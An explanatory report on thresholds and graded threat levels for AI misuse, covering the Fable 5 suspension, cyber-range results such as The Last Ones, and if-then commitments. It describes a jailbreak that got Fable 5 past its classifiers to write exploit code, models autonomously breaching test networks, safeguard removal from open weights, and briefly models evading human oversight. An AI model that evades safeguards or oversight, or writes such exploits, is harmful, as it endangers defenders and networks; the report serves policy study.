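# Thresholds and threat levels for AI misuse: agreeing when safeguards must apply

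## What a threshold is and what it can measure

In AI governance, a threshold is a point, fixed in advance, beyond which an AI developer must add further safeguards. Many thresholds concern misuse, which is harm that a person causes deliberately with the help of an AI system, such as when a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network or a terrorist uses one to work out how to make a pathogen. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about how dangerous misuse is today. A threshold lets them leave part of that disagreement unresolved and still agree on what would have to be true of a model before stronger safeguards became compulsory. Companies and governments agreed to work together on identifying thresholds at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and many leading developers now publish their own.

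### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disagreed about what a developer must do when its model has a dangerous capability, and they had no agreed threshold for settling the dispute. Anthropic had a new model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. On 9 June it released the model in two forms. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public with more safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous.

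Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past these protections. The model identified several vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

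The government regarded the bypass as a national security matter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in iTnews. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus.

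Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but denied that it mattered much. When it repeated the exercise on other models, every one it tried could produce the same exploit code, including several older and weaker ones. Anthropic had already warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), on the day of the order, that if a single narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

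Outside critics mostly wanted the order lifted or better justified. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. They were concerned about defenders, who use the same capability to find and fix flaws. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, gives the example of Mozilla, whose Firefox team used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities and then fixed them in one release. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), thought the government's legal authority plausible on its face but called the order a "standardless export letter". The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) objects that officials acted on criteria the public had never seen.

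Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised, in a privately negotiated agreement, to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. So the two sides did agree on required safeguards, but only after the release and only for one company. Anthropic said that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on such a bypass.

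### The three parts of a threshold

To settle such a dispute in advance, the parties would have to agree on what to measure, where to draw the line, and what the developer must do once a model crosses it.

In the Fable 5 case, all of this was undecided. The government's test, so far as it had one, was whether anyone could get a dangerous capability out of the public model at all. Anthropic looked at uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it. It found no uplift specific to its new model, because other models could do the same work. To place the line, Anthropic distinguished a narrow bypass, which unlocks one behaviour, from a universal bypass, which unlocks a whole class of behaviours, and it did not think a narrow one could justify a recall. The consequence could have been anything from a patch to the worldwide withdrawal that followed. The Atlantic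 Council proposal for public criteria addresses many of these questions. It would define the capabilities that trigger a review, the severity that separates a patchable bug from a national emergency, and the notice and appeal that a company gets.

When a model crosses a threshold, the required action is usually to apply mitigations, or safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, restrict who has access, or guard the model's files against theft. Most developers that have thresholds set them out in a safety framework, a published policy on which thresholds the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches one. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives a practical reason for writing this policy early. Protections against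 biological or advanced cyber risks can take a lot of money and time to build, so a company that waits for the danger to appear may not have them ready.

Thresholds differ most in what they measure, and the debate about misuse turns on four kinds.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a cutoff based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic calculation. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion. The Act classifies general-purpose models above that figure as posing "systemic risk", and their providers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and required less of the developers above it.

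A compute threshold is attractive because training compute is easy to determine. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, 2024) points out that a developer can forecast it before there is any model to test. But compute is only an indirect measure of risk. More compute has tended to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but both links are loose. The Frontier Model Forum observes that better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute than people used to think necessary, so that such a model falls below the threshold while large harmless ones take up evaluators' time. A compute threshold also doesn't account for safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, and so had the same training compute, but Anthropic put protections around one and mostly left them off the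 other.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a set level of what a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2026) collects the thresholds that companies had written for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations because it can automate either a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Amazon's threshold is based on uplift. A model reaches it if it would enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them, and if that help goes materially beyond other publicly available research and tools. Magic, a smaller developer, set a numerical threshold of a tenfold fall in what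 it costs an expert attacker to break critical infrastructure or discover new zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to the software's maker.

These are all capability thresholds, but they would not all apply to the same models. If public tools could already automate the discovery of valuable vulnerabilities, a new model with the same ability might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's.

Companies favour capability thresholds because they can test for them. A company or government institute can set the model tasks, or have people attempt tasks with its help, and compare the results with the threshold. The results are a closer measure of harm than a count of computing operations, but harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a capability, whether they have access to it, and how well prepared their targets are. Koessler and colleagues thought that companies setting these thresholds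 had mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and had neglected how likely it was to do so, which can make the thresholds too strict. Thresholds based on laboratory tests can also be too lenient, because the tests may miss ways people come to use a model after its release.

Meta tried to get around this by starting from the bad outcome. For one of its thresholds, the outcome is a model breaking into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help. Meta then describes a scenario in which that happens, followed by the capabilities the scenario needs. The Frontier Model Forum calls such thresholds outcome-based and regards them as a possible link between capability and risk. They tie the test to a particular harm but don't require anyone to estimate how likely it is.

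### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on harm, stated as a probability and a severity. Other industries have used such limits for decades, and Koessler and colleagues cite two examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator calls a risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Graded scales of danger for AI extend the same idea to more levels. For AI misuse, Koessler and colleagues suggest that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, but they don't give values for X and Y.

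In principle, a risk threshold measures what everyone wants to know, which is how much harm to expect. It does not block a model for having an alarming but harmless ability. It also puts different dangers into one unit, such as expected deaths or dollars lost, so that a company can check whether it is being far stricter about biology than about hacking. And a company that has set its limit beforehand will find it harder to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable when a finished product is waiting.

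But somebody has to produce the estimate, and at present nobody can do so reliably. Aviation regulators have long records of flights and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. AI developers have few past incidents to count and a product that people can turn to almost any purpose. At a meeting of regulators, companies and researchers during the 2025 AI summit in Paris, which OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes, some participants answered that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. That is a fair argument for starting. It is a weaker argument for trusting the first numbers, especially for misuse: engineers can learn how often a pump fails by watching other pumps, whereas an attacker who meets a safeguard looks for another way in. Koessler and colleagues add an awkward point about incentives, since a company that must show a figure below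 the limit has a reason to produce a low figure. The participants in Paris also warned that a precise-looking probability can conceal the value judgement in it, namely how safe is safe enough. (How one might actually calculate such a figure is easiest to follow with cyberattacks, a later subject.)

### Red lines

A red line is a capability or use that someone treats as unacceptable whatever safeguards are in place. If a model crosses one of the other kinds of threshold, its developer can add safeguards and carry on. Anthropic drew a red line when it refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

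A red line doesn't require anyone to estimate how well a safeguard works, which the two sides in the Fable 5 dispute could not agree on. It is simple to state, and anyone who proposes an exception has to do so openly. But it is very hard to draw around a capability that people also use for good. A ban on models that can find serious software vulnerabilities would have prevented Mozilla's 271 repairs. A red line therefore suits a use that almost everyone condemns better than a capability with both good and harmful uses. It also does not bind parties who reject it. The government responded to Anthropic's refusal by putting the company on a national security blacklist.

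Journalists often use the term "red line" more loosely. Computer Weekly used it in the headline *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* for the thresholds ministers had discussed in Seoul, which mark risks that would be unacceptable without safeguards. Those are ordinary thresholds, because a developer may go ahead once adequate safeguards exist.

### A division of labour

Koessler and colleagues use compute, capability and risk for different purposes. Compute is an initial filter to pick out the few models that deserve close examination, and should never by itself determine whether a model is released. Evaluators test a model and compare the results with the capability thresholds. If the model exceeds any of them, the developer must add safety measures or hold back. Risk is the basis for deciding where to set the capability thresholds.

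Under one proposal, a company would derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. It would first state how much risk it will accept, then build a risk model, which maps the routes from a capability to a harm. From there it would work backward to find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the accepted amount without further measures. For biological weapons, the accepted amount might be a number of expected deaths. The map would run from an AI model's ability to give usable instructions, through a malicious group's success in acquiring a weapon, to the resulting deaths, and it would have to account for how many such groups there are and how often they fail. The capability threshold would be the quality of instruction at which expected deaths would exceed the accepted number.

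They caution that because the estimates are so poor, risk should inform where the capability line goes but not dictate it. The Frontier Model Forum reached a similar arrangement, with compute as an initial filter and capability as the workable compromise. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative now, with the uncertainty built into the numbers, so that people can tell when a model is getting close. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a company that picks a capability line without estimating the risk has still made a guess about it, and Jackson and colleagues want the company to write that guess down. Writing it down will not make companies agree, however. The participants in Paris noted that developers model risk in different ways, which is one reason their approaches to setting thresholds differ.

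### What "capability threshold" includes

Capability thresholds are the kind used most in practice, but people use the term in two ways. Some mean only the capability, and treat the safeguards as a response that the developer works out separately. Others mean the capability together with the safeguards it requires. The OECD adopted the second meaning and acknowledged that others use the first.

Two companies can agree on a capability threshold but disagree about which safeguards it should trigger. Suppose both adopt the line "the model gives a biology undergraduate meaningful help in making a known pathogen". When a model crosses that line, one company adds a filter and releases the model to everybody, while the other restricts it to vetted laboratories. The companies agree on what to measure and where the line lies. A reporter could truthfully write that they agree on a capability threshold,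 but that would hide their disagreement about safeguards.

Something like this happened in the Fable 5 dispute. By Anthropic's own description, the underlying model was better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so it would have crossed almost any reasonable capability threshold. Both parties could have accepted that and still been in dispute, because they disagreed about whether the safeguards around the public version were good enough. A threshold based only on capability can't resolve that disagreement. Adding the required safeguards, and how well they must hold up against people trying to get past them, would at least give the parties something to check.

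### The Seoul commitments

The agreements that made thresholds an international task already raised the question of what counts as an adequate safeguard. On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, published by the British government (2024). They promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. A summary by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, makes plain that each company would decide for itself what was intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep the risk below its thresholds,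 and to publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

The next day, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union said they too planned to identify the thresholds at which the risk from an advanced model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They would work with companies, academics and civil society, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. They named two sources of severe risk: models that could meaningfully help non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight. They did not name cyberattacks, the subject of the Fable 5 dispute two years later. China took part in the discussions but did not sign, although the UK government's *New commitment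 to deepen work on severe AI risks* counts China among the places the 16 companies came from.

Companies have made more progress on their half than governments have on theirs. Many companies have published frameworks with thresholds, but in January 2026 Jackson and colleagues found that nobody had yet published a single, universally accepted set of the kind the ministers had in mind. In August 2026 the United States completed a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls de facto licensing. Under the executive order behind the framework, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to determine which models are covered.

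## Sudden changes in capability and graded threat levels

When a river rises past the top of its bank, each extra centimetre of water does much more damage than the one before. The top of the bank is an inflection point, a point at which a risk, or the capability behind it, starts to change much faster or changes in kind. The inflection point is a physical feature of the river, whereas the town chooses its threshold, the height at which it orders an evacuation. A sensible town sets the threshold below the top of the bank because evacuating takes time. The amber and red warnings it issues as the water rises are threat levels, which are steps on a graded scale of danger, each with measures attached.

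People who discuss AI misuse often fail to distinguish three claims. "The model has reached a critical level" can mean that the danger has begun to climb steeply, that the developer must now add safeguards, or only that the model has moved up a step on somebody's scale. Evidence can show whether a danger has risen suddenly, but not, by itself, what anyone should do about it.

### Whether misuse capability jumps or climbs

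For cyberattacks, the evidence up to early 2026 suggests that AI capability has been climbing fast. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks a "time horizon", which is the length of hacking task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 the institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Steady doubling has no inflection point, and where an exponential curve seems to turn sharply upward depends on the scale of the chart's axes.

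Then in April 2026 two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above the previous trend. The institute could not tell whether this was a one-time jump or the start of faster progress, and its tests were becoming too easy to show which. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

The same models' results on other measures are mixed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside analysis in which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), but its advantage at discovering flaws was less clear.

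The size of a jump also depends on how hard the test is. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security lab Irregular, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding new flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 15% to 30% on medium ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, so a test with only those would have shown no progress.

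### The Last Ones

The clearest candidate for a visible jump comes from The Last Ones (TLO), a simulated attack on a company network. The AI Security Institute uses it to test whether a model can carry out an intrusion from start to finish. The model starts with a foothold in a network of about 20 machines and has to reach a protected database and copy sensitive data out of it. The route has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each attempt has a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

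Most of the results below come from a table by Anterola and colleagues. The Kimi K3 result comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by Britain's UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

| Model | Released | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
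| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

The average number of steps climbs. Full completions stay at zero for almost two years and then leave it within a month.

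The April figures are easy to misread because they cover two versions of Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported the institute's first count, 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview and 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The 6 of 10 is for the later version, and the institute's post on that version lists three completions for GPT-5.5 instead of two. The average of 22 steps for Mythos Preview probably belongs to the earlier version, since with six completed runs, the other four would have averaged only seven steps each.

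By August 2026, four later publicly released models with closed weights had completed TLO, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts, and the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 was weaker, but its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download it.

The institute meanwhile built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the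 UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

These tests measure what a model can do under favourable conditions. The testers switched off the cyber safeguards of the US models. No security team was watching either network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start on Zero Energy. TLO also contains an intended route and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3, which succeeded once, can attack small, weakly defended company systems when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

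### A line at the first completion

Anterola and colleagues want a "harmonized threshold", a minimum threshold that all developers could share. For cyberattacks, they propose several thresholds of increasing severity. The lowest is the first non-zero rate of full completions on TLO, and a model that crosses it triggers enhanced safeguards. Higher thresholds cover models that discover vulnerabilities on their own and models that break into well-defended targets from start to finish.

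Their main reason is that a line between never completing a task and sometimes completing it is harder to dispute than a specific completion rate. If completion rates rise gradually, any threshold is about as easy to defend as the numbers near it. A 5% threshold would need a reason for not being 4% or 10%, and a developer whose model scored 6% would have a strong incentive to ask for one.

A sudden jump in capability makes it unnecessary, for a while, to agree on an exact threshold. Suppose the only models had scored 0 of 10 and 6 of 10. Thresholds of 5%, 20% and 50% would sort them the same way, so people who disagreed about the right number could still agree about every model. This lasts only until a model scores in between. Kimi K3, at 1 of 10, crosses a threshold set at the first completion but not one set at 20%, so the choice of number matters again.

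Anterola and colleagues also argue that the first completions came at the point where OpenAI and the AI Security Institute had independently identified a meaningful threshold. The dates don't support this for OpenAI, whose system card for GPT-5.6 lists GPT-5.3 Codex among the earlier models it had treated as "High" in cyber capability. GPT-5.3 Codex came out in February 2026 and completed TLO in none of its ten attempts.

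### How well the line holds up

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56% for 2 completions in 10, and from zero to about 31% for 0 in 10. These intervals overlap over most of their length. If GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were equally good and two of their twenty runs succeeded, both successes would come from GPT-5.5 about 24% of the time by chance. Anterola and colleagues list the late-2025 and early-2026 models with no completions as having a success rate below 5%, but showing that would take roughly sixty failures in a row.

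A model crosses the threshold only when the lower end of the exact confidence interval for its completion rate is above zero. This rule was meant to keep a single lucky run in a small sample from deciding the outcome, but one completion is always enough to cross the threshold. A model with a true rate of zero would never finish, so a single completion rules that rate out. After 1 success in 10, for example, the lower end is about 0.0025.

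This makes the result depend on the number of attempts, although the proposal was meant to avoid the need to choose a number. A model that finishes 2% of the time has an 18% chance of crossing the line in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. Fixing the number of attempts in advance, as proposed, stops a developer from choosing a convenient one, but somebody still has to pick it. A more demanding rule would require the lower end of the interval to be above 5%, for example, which takes 3 completions out of 10. Under that rule, GPT-5.5 would have crossed the line on the second count but not on the first.

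A model's performance also depends on its computing budget. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that scores 0 of 10 at the standard budget might finish at a larger one. They therefore make the budget part of the threshold, so that models can be compared fairly. Attackers can use more than the standard budget, though, and it is small for them. A full 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The weaker DeepSeek model would not get as far in such an attempt, but a criminal group could easily pay for ten times the tokens.

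A pass-or-fail measure can also turn steady progress into an apparent leap. Suppose that a model has the same chance of getting through each of the 32 steps and that one failure ends the attempt. Its chance of finishing is then that probability multiplied by itself 32 times:

- at 80% per step, it finishes fewer than one attempt in a thousand
- at 90%, about 3%
- at 95%, about 19%
- at 98%, about 52%

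The gain from 80% to 90% is the largest of these improvements, but it would probably go unnoticed in ten attempts, because a model at 90% per step has about a 70% chance of failing all ten. The later, smaller gains would look like a breakthrough. This is only an illustration, since real steps differ in difficulty and models tend to stall at particular ones, but Anterola and colleagues also multiply the chances of success at each phase in their model of an attack. More generally, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found in 2023 that many language model abilities that seemed to appear suddenly grew smoothly when the researchers gave credit for partial success.

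The jump may still be real. An intruder who completes 31 steps and then fails may come away with nothing, so harm can rise suddenly even when skill improves gradually. This is most true of an attacker who relies on the model for everything. A skilled human who can do the hard steps alone might gain a lot from a model that gets halfway, and the danger from that kind of attacker rose well before April 2026. Each kind of attacker may have a different inflection point.

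The first completion is a reasonable trigger for a closer look, but it is weaker evidence that capability changed in kind that month. Anterola and colleagues intend it as a tripwire that informs decisions about release without dictating them. They also chose this threshold in July 2026, when models had already crossed it. To agree on an inflection point in advance, the parties would have to predict where it will be or set the threshold early enough that being somewhat wrong doesn't matter.

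### What each step of a scale triggers

A single threshold divides models into those that need more safeguards and those that don't. A graded scale lets the response increase with the danger, and a developer can prepare for the next level while its models are still at the one below. Several developers have published such scales. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) date from 2023 and are modelled on biosafety levels for laboratories. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two levels, High and Critical. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025 has three levels. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published a framework with Concordia AI the same year that sorts models into coloured zones.

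| Scale | Step | What the step triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-2 | Baseline security and protections against misuse |
| | ASL-3 | Stronger security against theft of the model, and stricter protections against its use for weapons |
| OpenAI | High | Adequate safeguards before release |
| | Critical | Adequate safeguards during development as well |
| Meta (2025) | Moderate | Release with appropriate mitigations |
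| | High | No release until mitigations bring the risk down to moderate |
| | Critical | Development stops, and only a few experts keep access |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Green | Routine deployment with monitoring |
| | Yellow | Stronger mitigations and controlled deployment |
| | Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both |

Developers can attach very different requirements to the same word. Under Meta's 2025 framework, development of a "critical" model must stop. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first Critical model, and it released the model two days later.

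Both policies can be reasonable, because the scales measure different things. OpenAI rates what the model can do and then asks whether the safeguards are sufficient. Meta considers mitigations when it assigns a rating, so its "critical" describes a danger that remains after the company has looked for ways to reduce it. The Shanghai laboratory's "red" is closer to Meta's "critical" than to OpenAI's. In tests the laboratory published in July 2025, no model reached the red zone for any risk, and every model was in the green zone for cyberattacks.

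Astra shows how a sudden gain in capability can lead a company to delay a model and strengthen its safeguards. To rule out the Critical level for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had tested that model on widely used, well-protected software, where it found promising flaws but produced no complete attack of critical severity. Astra did produce working attacks of this kind in expert-led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. The company acted once it suspected that Astra might reach the Critical level. It more or less had to act before it had proof, since a rule about development is of little use if it is applied after development is over. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation of its internal systems,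 encryption of saved versions of the model, and monitoring of everything the model does in internal use. At release, OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

A threat level is of little use if reaching it triggers no action. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, also had low and medium levels, but the company removed them in 2025 because it did not use them in day-to-day decisions. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain. Readers can see which way the company's judgement moved, but "low" works as a threat level only if Anthropic also states what it must do differently at that level.

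A scale can also run out of levels. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber capability in February 2026, and by September it had reached Critical, the top level of its published scale. Anthropic's original policy left ASL-4 for the company to define later. This avoided writing rules for models nobody understood yet, but meant the company had to define the level before a model reached it.

### Two terrorism alert systems

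Governments have run graded public scales for terrorism for more than twenty years, with mixed results. President George W. Bush created the US Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September. It had five colours: green for a low risk of attack, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe. The founding directive required officials to consider how credible, specific and imminent a threat was and how grave its consequences might be, but it did not define how much of any of these separated yellow from orange. Federal agencies had to prepare protective measures for each colour, but the public usually learned only that it should be more vigilant.

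In nine years the national level never fell below yellow. Officials raised it to orange several times and used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. The level for air travel then stayed at orange until the system ended. Travellers who heard the same warning for more than four years had little reason to act on it. In 2009 a government task force reported public indifference and a lack of confidence in the system, and in 2011 the Department of Homeland Security withdrew it. Under the replacement, which had no colours, officials issued alerts about particular threats, with advice on what to do and whatever details they could release. Each alert expired on a set date unless officials extended it.

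Britain has published its own five levels since 2006, and still uses them. Each stands for a judgement of likelihood:

- low: an attack is highly unlikely
- moderate: an attack is possible but not likely
- substantial: an attack is likely
- severe: an attack is highly likely
- critical: an attack is highly likely in the near future

The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a group of analysts based at the security service MI5, sets the threat level for international terrorism independently of ministers. The government has a separate scale of response levels for protective security, so the threat level doesn't by itself determine the security measures at every building. After the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, the threat level rose to critical, and soldiers took over guard duties at some sites to free up armed police. The level came down four days later.

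The British system has weaknesses too. The public can't check the secret intelligence behind a threat level. The level also stood at severe from 2014 to 2019, except for two short spells at critical, and that is a long time to expect people to stay on heightened alert. But anyone can look up what each level means, the top levels have had visible consequences, and officials have shown they will lower them.

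Most of the AI scales have attached actions, and several have reasonably clear criteria. It is harder to provide a way to lower the threat level. A terrorist threat recedes when police arrest the plotters, but a model doesn't lose its ability to break into networks. Safeguards can be relaxed only when something else changes, such as when other safeguards improve or defenders have had time to repair their systems. Meta's scale allows for this by letting mitigations move a model from high to moderate. Astra will remain Critical on OpenAI's scale, but the company can loosen the measures. It planned to extend the advanced cyber functions to more defenders after launch, and once new security requirements were in place, it restarted a large training run that it had paused.

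The AI Security Institute notes that once a developer has published a model's weights (the files needed to run it), people can remove the safeguards and share copies, and the developer can no longer monitor how they use the model or withdraw it. The threat level for an open-weight model therefore has to be right before release, because changing it later cannot bring back the copies.

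## Why a line agreed in advance might produce agreement

A threshold has to be in place before anyone knows how dangerous the next model will be, so people must agree on it while they still disagree about the danger. Supporters give four reasons why this is possible. People who disagree about the present danger can agree on what evidence would settle the matter. They judge more honestly before a particular product is at stake. If the same minimum applies to every developer, none of them loses business by being careful. And outsiders can check a clear threshold more easily than a company's general assurance that its model is safe. Each of these claims has a weak point, and the one about competition holds only under certain conditions, which a small worked example shows.

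### Agreeing on what would show the danger

An if-then commitment is a promise to apply a named safeguard if a named capability appears, and to delay the model if the safeguard isn't ready. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives an example about chemical and biological weapons. The commitment takes effect if a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person in the example has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and must keep the model's weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do this should not deploy the model, or even store it.

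People with opposite forecasts can both accept such a promise without either having to persuade the other. Suppose the safeguards would cost $100 million. A sceptic who sees a 5% chance of ever needing them expects the promise to cost $5 million, plus the price of testing. Someone who puts the chance at 60% expects the promise to lead to the safeguards, probably soon.

Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. But people with other starting points have proposed much the same thing. A group of researchers who wanted policy to follow evidence called for a blueprint matching possible conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted the resemblance.

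People can also disagree about why a safeguard matters. An official may want to keep pathogens away from terrorists, while a company lawyer worries about liability and an investor about the share price. When such people still settle on the same rule, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the result an incompletely theorized agreement. In Sunstein (1994), *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he gives the example of people who agree that a speed limit of 60 miles per hour makes sense, and that it applies to a driver named Jones, without sharing a theory of criminal punishment. Likewise, people can agree to protect endangered species even if some want to do so for nature's own sake and others because an obscure plant might one day yield a medicine.

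Sunstein also gives the example of the commission that wrote the US sentencing guidelines, which relied on past practice instead of working out from principle how much punishment each crime deserved. He quotes Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, who said the commission couldn't work this out because there were good arguments pointing in opposite directions. Breyer suggested that anyone who doubted this could ask their friends to rank all crimes by the punishment each deserved and see whether the lists matched.

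In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) brought the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement into AI policy. They wanted researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with those who worry about far more advanced systems. They argue that such an agreement suits a problem when the underlying disagreement won't end soon and practical action is urgent. AI misuse seems to meet both conditions, although someone who thinks the danger is remote would dispute the urgency. Stix and Maas admit that recommending such an agreement already assumes the problem is urgent.

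### When the argument moves to the test

A threshold may only postpone disagreement. People argue about whether a test result shows that a model has the capability, and then about whether a safeguard is good enough, instead of about whether AI is dangerous. Sunstein describes this happening in law, where US legislators have often created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety", leaving others to work out what those words required. The Seoul commitments, which call risks intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", work in the same way. Stix and Maas consider this kind of vague agreement the worst outcome, because it discourages people from arguing about principles and doesn't produce a policy.

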